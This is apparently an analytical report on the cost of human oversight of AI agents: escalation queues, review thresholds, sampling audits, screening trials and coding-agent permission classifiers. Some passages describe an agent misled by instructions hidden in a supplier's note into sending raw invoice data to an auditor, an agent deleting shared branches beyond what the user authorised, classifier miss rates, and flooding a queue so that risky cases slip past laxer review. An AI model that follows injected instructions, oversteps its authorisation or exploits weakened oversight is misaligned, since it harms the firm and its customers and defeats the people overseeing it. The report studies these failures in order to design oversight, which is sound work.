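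Employees responded to the flood of agent requests by devoting more of their interactive sessions to what the study calls meta-work, such as planning for agents, monitoring them and writing instructions for them. The share of these sessions rose from 10% to 22%, though the figures are approximate because an automatic classifier labelled 2,000 sampled chats from one-line summaries. Some employees built an agent to sort other agents' requests. One engineer complained that the agents have no sense of urgency, and compared them to children who demand help with a juice box in the same tone they would use for a cut finger.

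Anthropic sells the product it is studying, and it published totals without the underlying data, so outsiders can't check them. The company also tripled in size within a year. To separate the effect of agents from that growth, the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters wrote much more code afterwards. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and those with a lot of code to write may have adopted them sooner.

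### Other companies

Outside AI laboratories, the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from interviews. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. These companies are all Anthropic's customers, and the interviews don't provide waiting times to use in a queue formula.

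AI can use up other people's attention. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes what interviewees called a "Claude grenade". An enthusiastic user generates seven pages of instructions and sends them to the IT team, or has Claude email the whole company. The message takes seconds to send, but each recipient may need more than ten minutes to work out what it means. In terms of the formula, the sender has raised the arrivals and lowered the capacity at once. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions, a mistake that only someone who knows the business would notice.

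AI can now draft some legal documents, so law firms have junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together. This takes two people's time for each document, which is more than the review strictly needs, but it lets the juniors build the judgement they used to get from drafting. A firm concerned only with its queue would have the senior lawyer review alone, and might have nobody able to review drafts in ten years.

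### Escalating less when the queue is long

In *Operating Imperfect AI* (February 2026), Wang and Rachev model experts' capacity to override the AI as a congested queue and work out which cases a firm should send there. They argue that a firm with a fixed team of experts should not assign a fixed burden to each human decision, as most designs for passing cases to people do, because each case added to the queue delays all those behind it.

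In their model, cases arrive at random, and the AI immediately gives each a risk score. The firm then either lets the AI decide, and bears the expected cost of a mistake, or sends the case to the experts, and pays for the review and the delay. The cost of the delay is what Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity: the extra cost, over the long run, of having one more case in the queue. The best policy is to escalate a case when

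expected cost of an AI mistake ≥ cost of the review + shadow price of capacity

Suppose a doubtful payment carries an expected loss of $50 and a review costs $10. When the experts are idle, the shadow price might be $5, and the firm should escalate the payment. When 30 cases are waiting, the shadow price might be $60, and the firm should let the AI decide. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold for escalation never falls as the backlog grows, so the firm reviews less when it is busy.

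The AI can also become less reliable for a while, for instance when fraudsters change their methods. Mistakes then do more harm, which favours escalating more cases, but the firm can also expect a rush of cases, which favours saving the experts' time. The paper shows that the firm should escalate more only if the greater harm from mistakes outweighs the need to save the experts' time. It assumes that this condition holds for high-stakes work, where a missed fraud does far more harm than a delay.

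Any such rule has a limit. Suppose a firm has decided that certain cases are too risky for the AI to handle alone. If these cases arrive faster, on average, than the experts can decide them, either the queue grows indefinitely or the firm breaks its own safety rule. For example, if 600 cases arrive an hour and 5% are too risky, the experts get 30 an hour, which three experts can manage if each decides 12 an hour. If the AI is unreliable for a tenth of the time, and the share of risky cases rises to 20% during those periods, the average rises to 39 an hour and the firm needs a fourth expert.

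Four experts can keep the queue from growing forever, but cases could still wait a long time. During an eight-hour bad spell the experts would receive 120 cases an hour and decide 48, leaving a backlog of 576 that would take another 32 working hours to clear. A firm that wants quick answers in a crisis needs many more people than the average caseload requires, and most of them will have little to do on an ordinary day.

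The model's assumptions are optimistic. The firm knows how reliable its AI currently is, and experts make no costly mistakes and work at the same pace however long the queue gets. The rule about backlogs also creates a problem for a restrained actor. If review becomes laxer when the queue is long, a fraudster, a badly behaved agent or anyone else who can flood the queue can get risky cases past the experts. The firm can prevent this by setting a level of risk above which a person always decides, and accepting the wait.

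### What the remedies cost

Suppose a reviewer receives 11 requests an hour and returns each one after an average of one hour. The firm can shorten that delay or make it matter less, but every way of doing so has a drawback.

Batching means deciding similar requests together at set times. It saves time in the same way as merging the five approvals in the 100-hour job. If recalling the background takes three of the five minutes per decision, a batch of 11 takes 25 minutes instead of 55, because the reviewer recalls it only once. With one batch an hour, the average request takes about 45 minutes from arrival to decision, which is faster than deciding each request as it comes. With two batches a day, the reviewer spends about three hours on approvals instead of more than seven, but the average request takes nearly three working hours. Batching therefore suits agents that have plenty of other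 work to do while they wait. It saves little if the requests have nothing in common, and somebody still has to pick out the urgent ones.

A firm can also give approval in advance. An employee might allow the agents to pay any of 40 named suppliers up to $5,000 each until the end of the month. Payments within those limits involve no wait. If they make up three quarters of the requests, fewer than three an hour remain. These will tend to be harder, but even at ten minutes each, the average time falls to about 18 minutes. However, nobody checks the pre-approved payments individually, so if a fraudster sends a false invoice in the name of an approved supplier, the agents pay it and nobody sees it until later. The firm also has to keep the limits up to date, since a supplier that was sound in January may be bankrupt by June.

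With asynchronous approval, the agent files its request and works on something else, as in the example that opened this section. The firm keeps its throughput, although the waiting job gets no faster. The agent may even continue with the same job, assuming the answer will be yes. If the reviewer refuses one request in 20, the firm throws away a twentieth of the work done in the meantime, which is a small loss when agents cost little to run. This is safe only if the agent can undo everything it does before the answer arrives. Approvals can also become outdated. A payment that the firm could afford when the agent asked may overdraw the account by the time somebody approves it, so the agent has to check again before it acts.

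Hiring a second reviewer is the most straightforward remedy. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, gives the queue formula for several reviewers. With two sharing one queue, the average time falls from an hour to just over six minutes. The firm pays twice as much in wages, and each reviewer is idle more than half the time. Whether that is expensive depends on the escalation rate. A fully busy reviewer who costs $60 an hour adds five cents to each agent action at a 1% rate and a dollar at 20%. The second reviewer must also work alongside the first, since a second layer of approval would add another wait. Suitable people may be hard to find. Hochstein observes that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, and at Anthropic the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%.

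AI can also summarise the file for the reviewer. If this cuts the average decision from five minutes to three, the reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour and a request takes under seven minutes. That is almost as good as adding a second reviewer and costs much less. But the reviewer is then relying on an AI system to identify problems in an AI system's work. A reviewer who checks the summary against the file may take longer than before, and one who doesn't will miss whatever it leaves out. The summary also has to be short, or reading it will use up the time it was meant to save.

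If these measures are not enough, the firm has to limit what enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a rule for institutions that receive large amounts of AI output: each verified submitter gets an allowance, and any submission beyond it carries a cost. A firm could similarly cap each team's daily approval requests, so that a team whose agents ask too often has to improve those agents. However, the cap would also penalize teams that have a genuine run of difficult cases.

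*SARC* adds automatic refusal as a last resort for requests that nobody reviews in time. The agents then miss some work they should have done, and the firm learns from complaints that it has too few reviewers. Approving the requests by default would keep the work moving, but it would replace the required sign-off with a veto that reviewers had no time to use.

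## Passing only the exceptions to a human

Exception-only escalation shortens a reviewer's queue by letting the AI settle most cases itself, whereas a cap on requests makes teams ask less often. The system scores each case, for instance by estimating the probability that a payment is fraudulent. If the score is below the firm's threshold, the system pays immediately, without human review. If the score is above it, the system holds the payment and shows an employee the invoice and anything else it has found, and the employee approves or refuses the payment.

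### When a look is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a case does harm if the AI acts alone, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of having a person look. The catch rate, *q*, is the share of harmful cases that the person stops. On average a look prevents a loss of *q* × *p* × *L*, so the firm should escalate a case when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*q* × *L*)

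Suppose it costs $5 for an employee to check a payment, a bad payment loses $10,000, and the employee catches half of the bad payments they check. If a payment has probability *p* of being bad, checking it prevents an average loss of $5,000 × *p*. That exceeds $5 when *p* is above 0.1%, so an employee should check every payment above that threshold.

Wang and Rachev's rule for a congested queue is the same rule with a catch rate of 100% and the cost of delay included in *c*. If each extra case causes $15 worth of delay to the others, a review costs $20 and the threshold rises to 0.4%. A poor catch rate also raises the threshold, to 1% if the employee stops only one bad payment in 20. Under this rule, a firm therefore reviews fewer payments when its reviewers are worse at catching bad ones. It could respond by ending review altogether or by improving its reviewers.

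The threshold determines how much the AI handles alone and how many errors get through. Suppose the firm makes 10,000 payments a month. The AI scores 9,000 of them at 0.01%, 900 at 0.2% and 100 at 5%, and the scores are accurate.

| Payments an employee looks at | Share the AI handles alone | Bad payments let through | Cost of looks | Looks plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.7 | $0 | $77,000 |
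| The riskiest 100 | 99% | 5.2 | $500 | $52,500 |
| The riskiest 1,000 | 90% | 4.3 | $5,000 | $48,000 |
| All 10,000 | 0% | 3.85 | $50,000 | $88,500 |

The first 100 reviews stop 2.5 bad payments, the next 900 stop 0.9, and the last 9,000 stop fewer than 0.5. With these numbers, reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing, and the 0.1% threshold is the cheapest option in the table.

A firm that counts only its own losses will send too few cases to a human. If a bad payment costs the firm $10,000 and its customers another $90,000, a threshold that counted everyone's loss would be 0.01%, which is lower than the threshold that is cheapest for the firm.

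Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both *c* and *q* in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Median time per decision | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 45.0% | 8.3% |
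| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| The same facts, arranged around what the action would lead to | 33.2 seconds | 75.8% | 14.2% |

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the best screen costs about 28 cents more in reviewer time per decision than the quickest one. On a request with a 1% chance of losing $10,000, it prevents about $31 more in expected losses. So a firm that gives its reviewers a quick screen to save time probably loses more than it saves.

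Refusing harmless requests can cost the firm more than the reviewer's time. If each such refusal costs $20 in delay and rework, refusals under the best screen add about $2.80 per harmless request, five times the reviewer's pay for the decision. That cost also belongs in *c*.

Catch rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. Half the requests in the study were harmful, and people who see one bad payment in a thousand have less reason to stay alert. The study was also small, and Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that the last two screens perform equally well.

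### When the scores are wrong

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 0.2% of the payments the AI scores at 0.2% go wrong. Suppose the 9,000 payments that the AI scores at 0.01% actually go wrong 0.2% of the time. Then 18 of them are bad and the firm loses $180,000. Having employees check all 9,000 would have cost $45,000 and prevented $90,000 of the losses, but under the rule no employee sees any of them because their scores are too low.

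This mistake is fairly easy to fix once somebody notices it, because the AI may still rank payments in the right order, and the firm can then lower the threshold. A wrong ranking is worse, because a fraudster who has learned what a normal invoice looks like may get the lowest score of all, and the firm would then have to review nearly every payment to catch the fraud.

To notice either problem, the firm has to check many of the cases the AI handled alone, because the rates are so low. In 5,000 payments, it would expect five bad ones if the true rate is 0.1% and ten if it is 0.2%, and it could easily find seven at either rate.

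A score that works in one place may also work badly in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of AI that reads breast X-rays. Given one scan with cancer and one without, the AI on average scores the scan with cancer higher about 89% of the time. But in a new screening programme, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%, and neither the age nor the design of the studies explains the spread. The review concludes that each programme has to validate the AI on its own patients.

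### Coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file change and shell command. Some users avoided this by turning off all permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a middle option, in which another AI model checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic warned at launch that the check would still allow some risky actions and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

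Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system decides which actions to allow. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go straight through. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them later. Other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a classifier, an AI model that checks them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and is instructed to block when in doubt. If that judgement is to block, it reasons through the action before making a final decision.

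The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action, a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

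When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If it is running without a user to ask, it stops instead.

Anthropic measured the trade-off on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions:

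| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both judgements | 0.4% | 17% |

The second judgement cuts false alarms to about a twentieth but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions let through. In the earlier example, 40 agents each take 30 actions an hour, and a reviewer can decide 12 requests an hour. If every false alarm went to the reviewer, the quick judgement alone would produce 102 requests an hour, and both judgements together would produce about five.

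The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the system with synthetic cases designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

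In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier has replaced most human checks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before being wrongly blocked 20 times, so Claude Code will mostly alert a user when an agent keeps trying things it shouldn't. A dangerous action that the classifier misses never reaches a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at Gusto, which uses auto mode, the classifier blocked something in only about 10% of sessions.

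People still decide what the agent should do, and at companies such as Adobe and Nuro engineers review the finished code. That review can stop bad code from reaching customers, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting something while it works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action. In its trial with 1,053 paid testers, however, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

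According to the same announcement, users of auto mode among team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). If auto mode caused the whole difference, approving actions by hand would reduce output to 80% of what it is with auto mode (1/1.25).

There are good reasons to doubt that auto mode caused the difference. The announcement gives the figure in a single sentence and doesn't explain how Anthropic compared the groups. These customers chose whether to turn auto mode on, and the ones who did may have been heavier users or had more work that suited agents. An agent that nobody interrupts might also split its work into more, smaller pull requests. However, some of the other users had already turned their prompts off, which would make the effect of removing prompts look smaller than it is. A before-and-after comparison of the same people would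 be more convincing, and random assignment would be more convincing still.

Anthropic writes that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At 16 seconds each, the shortest median time in Hossain and colleagues' study, a hundred decisions take 27 minutes, or about 6% of an eight-hour day, so the time spent answering prompts can't easily explain a 25% difference. If the effect is real, most of it probably comes from agents continuing to work while their user is at lunch or in a meeting.

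This evidence doesn't show how much of the full-automation gain auto mode keeps. Measuring that would require a third group whose agents ran with no checks, and a measure of output without AI. The share is probably high, since a false alarm happens only about once in 250 harmless actions and usually makes the agent retry just once. But a high share would mostly show that an AI check is fast. It would be little evidence of how much human decisions reduce the gain, because auto mode leaves so few decisions to humans.

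### Breast screening

Breast cancer screening has much better evidence, including a large randomised trial. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Sweden's MASAI trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*) tested whether AI could decide which scans need two readers. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to read each scan without the marks before switching them on. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

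Results for the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, did not appear until 2026. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

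| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

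Full automation would have eliminated all the readings, so this design kept 44% of the possible saving. It could not have kept more than about half, because a radiologist still read every scan. MASAI is therefore a cautious version of exception-only escalation, in which the AI decides how many radiologists read each scan but never decides a case alone.

A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further by letting the AI clear low-risk scans with no human reading. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial applied this method and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women. The AI method cut the radiologists' workload by 64% and found 15% more cancers, but it also recalled 15% more women, a larger increase than the trial had allowed for. The extra recalls came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis,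 a three-dimensional scan, the recall rate was stable and the workload fell just as much.

Extra recalls can cancel the time AI saves, because a recall takes far longer than a reading. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allow one minute for a reading and an hour for the assessment after a recall. They calculate that Norway's screening programme needs 6.5 working years of reading annually, and that replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 of them. If the share of women recalled also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 working years, which is more than the AI would save. A rise to just under 5% would be enough to cancel the saving. If the Spanish results carried over to Norway, the programme would save about 4.1 working years of reading, and extra recalls would take up 0.9 of them.

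By the same reasoning, removing the radiologists altogether could increase the total time spent. The AI gave its top score of 10 to 7.2% of the women in MASAI's AI group, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the group. Even among the very highest scores, where Hernström and colleagues had told them to recall everyone except obvious false alarms, they recalled 39%. If the hospital had automatically recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have made about 2,700 more recalls. At an hour each, these would have taken more than twice as long as all the radiologists' readings for that group. A fully automated programme would presumably set a stricter cut-off for recall, but then it would miss some of the cancers that radiologists found among the lower scores. MASAI had no group without radiologists, so it can't show which cut-off would work or how many cancers full automation would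 find.

Reading is also a small part of the job. Hovda and colleagues put it at 9% of the work of Norway's breast radiologists, who also see patients with symptoms, assess recalled women and discuss doubtful scans. Automating all reading would cut their total work by 9%, and a 44% reduction in reading would cut it by 4%. A clinic that used MASAI's method could therefore handle about 95% as many patients as one that automated all of its reading, assuming that recalls stayed the same. The human step gives up more than half of the saving on reading but little of the clinic's overall speed, because humans still do most of the work either way. In the earlier example of a 100-hour job, the human step gave up little of the saving but most of the speed.

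MASAI dropped the second reading of lower-risk scans, which may be quicker to read than high-risk ones, so the saving in hours could be smaller than the 44% reduction in readings.

MASAI also tested one AI product in one country with a low recall rate. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method anyway, according to Lund University. A larger trial, announced in November 2026, is under way in England and is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

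### Remote help for robotaxis

A robotaxi that can't find a way past a blocked lane can send a request for help to a remote employee. The car waits in traffic, possibly with a passenger inside, so a delay matters more than it does for an escalated invoice.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each car asks for help twice an hour and an answer takes a minute on average. A fleet of 1,000 cars with 40 assistants on duty has one assistant for every 25 cars. This saves 96% of the labour of 1,000 drivers, and by standard queueing formulas, a car waits about two seconds for an assistant. A fleet of 25 cars with one assistant has the same ratio, but its cars wait about five minutes, because requests often arrive while the only assistant is busy. Passing only the exceptions to a human therefore favours large operators, at least where quick answers are important.

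The ratio of staff to cars doesn't by itself show how much of the gain from full automation a company keeps. In the large fleet, requests hold up each car for about two minutes an hour, which suggests that the car keeps about 97% of its driving time. But a car that could never ask for help would still meet the blocked lane, and would have to wait or take a risk. The comparison depends on how often it would do each, and with what result. The ratio also depends on whether a company counts only the assistants on duty or everyone it employs, since keeping one post staffed around the clock takes at least four people who work 40 hours a week.

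### How often an agent should ask during a long task

A threshold for single cases can fail when an agent's task has many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 0.05% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. Every step is below the 0.1% threshold, so the agent never asks for a review. But the whole task has a 2.5% chance of causing the loss, and a $5 review at the right moment, with a 50% catch rate, would prevent about $120 of expected losses.

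Steps that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. Misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a system that scores only the request to send would be unlikely to escalate it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89% of the violations in their tests. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of attempts that ended in a forbidden action fell from 43% to 5% for one of the agents.

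*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, considers when people should check an agent's work. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. The agents worked to the end before anyone checked, and seven of the eight participants disliked this. When the result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there.

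Their model chooses the checks that minimise the total expected time. For any possible next check, the expected time until the task is finished is the sum of:

- the time the user needs to confirm the current state
- the probability that every step since the last check was right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step that could be the first wrong one, the probability that it is, multiplied by the time to find the mistake, correct it, redo the work and finish the task from there

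The algorithm starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point. In one five-step example, the first two steps are 70% reliable and the others 85% to 90%. The best plan for a user who has confirmed step 1 is to check after steps 2 and 3, then let the agent run until the final check after step 5.

A simplified version shows what drives the result. Suppose every step has the same small probability *e* of going wrong, a check takes *c* seconds, and after a mistake the user and the agent spend *d* seconds on each step since the last check, either inspecting it or redoing it. With a check every *k* steps, checking costs *c*/*k* seconds per step and mistakes cost about *e* × *k* × *d*. The sum is smallest when

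*k* = √(*c* / (*e* × *d*))

If a check takes 20 seconds and each step takes 10 seconds and has a 2% chance of error, it is best to check every ten steps. Supervision and repairs then add about four seconds per step, compared with about 20 when checking after every step and about seven when checking only at the end of a 30-step task.

Because of the square root, the number of checks falls more slowly than the number of errors. An agent with a quarter of the errors needs half as many checks. Liang's calculation, which keeps the reliability of each stretch of work constant, gives about a quarter as many. The results differ because a person minimising time benefits from a better agent partly by checking less and partly by repairing fewer mistakes.

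To test the full model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that made realistic mistakes in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. People finished 13.5% sooner when they checked at the times the model recommended than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the recommended schedule. More frequent checks made the work faster here because they kept the agent from building on its mistakes.

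In both versions, though, people checked the result and had the agent fix it, so neither was full delegation. A full delegator would have accepted the faulty shopping order and finished first. The advantage also depends on agents making mistakes fairly often. Zhou and colleagues started from benchmarks on which agents completed roughly 30% to 60% of long tasks, and agents have since become much more reliable.

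The model also assumes that a check never misses a mistake, although three participants in the first study noticed that the cooking game had gone wrong and still couldn't find the first error. It also treats a mistake only as lost time. An agent can put a wrong item back and refill the shopping basket in a few minutes, but if it has paid a fraudster, redoing the step doesn't recover the money.

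## Checking a sample of the work

Reviewing a sample of the agents' work can't recover money paid to a fraudster either. But the agents never wait for the review, so a restrained actor can work as fast as a full delegator, and its only extra cost is the reviewers' pay. The actor also learns how often its agents go wrong.

Suppose a share *p* of the agents' actions are wrong, and an employee checks *n* actions chosen at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − *p* of being fine, so the probability that all of them are fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It follows that:

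chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of actions are wrong, 300 checks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At $5 a check, checking 300 of the agents' 10,000 actions would cost $1,500, or 3% of the $50,000 cost of full review.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the error rate, so an error rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Conversely, if 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which presents a set of AI agents that finds and pools studies of human–AI collaboration, reports checking 30 papers by hand at each stage of the finished system. It calls this a sanity check, which is fair, since finding no errors in 30 papers would still be compatible with errors in nearly 10% of the rest.

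Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch only half of the errors in the work they check, 300 checks give a 78% chance of finding at least one, and reaching 95% takes 600 checks.

As long as the agents keep doing the same kind of work, 300 checks are as informative about a million actions as about 10,000. If agents do 100 times as much work, a firm that only wants to know its error rate can keep the same sample size, whereas the number of escalations would grow with the work. But faster agents do more damage before anybody notices. At 12 checks an hour, 300 checks take 25 hours. In that time, agents that take 1,000 actions an hour make about 250 more mistakes, and agents 100 times faster make about 25,000 more.

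### What a sample misses

Suppose one of the 10,000 actions is catastrophic, such as emptying the firm's bank account. A sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the employee would have to check 9,500 actions, and would still find it only after the money had gone.

Sampling works much better for mistakes that are frequent, small and repairable. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 payments a month are slightly wrong, costing $50 each, or $5,000 in total. The sample contains about three of them, and correcting them recovers $150, a tenth of what the checks cost. The checks pay for themselves only if someone traces the three mistakes to a common cause, such as a supplier's discount that the agents keep misreading. If fixing it prevents half of all the mistakes, the firm saves $2,500 a month.

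The error rate also depends on what the reviewer counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by three AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into written records. Reviewers flagged between 28% and 97% of the same notes, depending on the review standard. Checking only a fifth of the notes gave an error rate within four percentage points of the rate for the full set, so the standard mattered far more than the sample size. The reviewers seem to have been AI models, but human reviewers also have to decide how serious an omission must be before it counts as an error.

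A larger sample reduces uncertainty only about the kind of cases sampled, according to *ASSERT* (2026), which presents a method for auditing generative AI. For example, a firm that checks ordinary invoices in January can't assume the same error rate in December, when many staff are away and fraud attempts are more frequent.

### Choosing what to check

A purely random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but finds few errors when they are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments with accurate risk scores, 7.7 payments were bad on average, and five were among the 100 with the highest scores. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.23 bad payments on average. Checking the riskiest 100 and a random 200 of the others would take the same time and find about five, if the reviewer missed nothing.

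The random 200 are still worth checking in case the scores are wrong, but they are a fairly weak test. About 1.5% of the supposedly safe payments would have to be bad for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Researchers sometimes choose a sample to cover different kinds of work. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, compared its automatic grading with human readers' judgments on 240 of 1,440 AI outputs. The sample had equal numbers from each level of difficulty and at least two from every score band that contained any outputs. It included outputs that scored zero because a grading mistake matters most there. A sample like this over-represents unusual work, so anyone who wants the overall error rate has to weight the results to match the real mix.

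A reviewer can estimate the error rate from a small random sample, but would have to check 80% of the work to bring the rate from 5% down to 1% by correcting the errors found. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tries to reduce that share by using the AI's confidence in each decision. Its policy audits as few decisions as possible while keeping the rate of uncorrected errors close to or below a target. If 90% of the errors were among the least confident fifth of decisions, checking only that fifth would cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%. The method needs no assumptions about how errors arise, but it assumes that the auditor corrects every error in an audited decision. Audited decisions also have to wait for the auditor, so the method saves less time than checking afterwards.

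### Acceptance sampling in factories

Factories have long made the amount of checking depend on what inspectors find. Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) contains rules that the Bell telephone system used for its equipment. An inspector examines a sample from each batch and, if it contains more defects than the rule allows, examines the whole batch and replaces every defective piece.

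One of their examples is a batch of 1,000 pieces. Normally 0.45% of pieces are defective, and the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 3% are. Several rules give this protection, but they require different amounts of work:

| Pieces in the sample | Defects allowed | Chance that a normal batch fails | Average pieces inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
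| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The smallest sample leads to the most inspection overall, because a single defect sends many good batches to full inspection. The rule that requires the least inspection is to examine 170 pieces and allow two defects.

If the share of defective pieces rises to 3%, 90% of batches fail, and the average number inspected under that rule rises from 205 to 917. Dodge and Romig found that this encouraged factories to control quality during production, because poor quality led to a large inspection bill. They also described double sampling, in which a borderline first sample leads to a second sample instead of immediate full inspection.

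A firm could treat 1,000 letters drafted by its agents in the same way. At 12 letters an hour, reading a sample of 170 takes about 14 hours, and reading them all takes about 83. The whole batch has to wait until the sample has been read, so this is a sign-off, and it is slower than checking afterwards. But it lets the firm stop a bad batch before any customer receives a letter.

The factory rules have limits that also apply to AI. Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect and that each batch comes from a common source. A firm that changes its AI model halfway through the letters therefore has two batches. Dodge and Romig also cautioned that sampling may be unsuitable for vital characteristics when it is feasible to inspect every piece.

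### Audits as a deterrent

Audits of people can work even when the auditor corrects nothing, because people who expect an audit may behave better. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. In randomly chosen subdistricts, 283 villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual chance of an audit, about 4%.

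To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. The researchers also surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages. They then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some material disappears even when nobody steals, so Olken built four short test roads to find out how much.

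In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported spending on the roads was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this to 19.2%. The size of the effect is uncertain, and in one version of the analysis it is only 4.8 percentage points. A broader measure, which includes structures such as culverts and retaining walls, fell by about nine points in every version.

The threat of an audit seems to have been enough. Some villages had one audit during construction and one after, while most had only the later audit, which took place after the engineers had measured the roads. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, an audit cost $500, and villages were $245 better off per audit after all costs.

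Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing, though. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most of these, such as missing receipts, wouldn't support a prosecution. Officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. The estimates suggest that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%.

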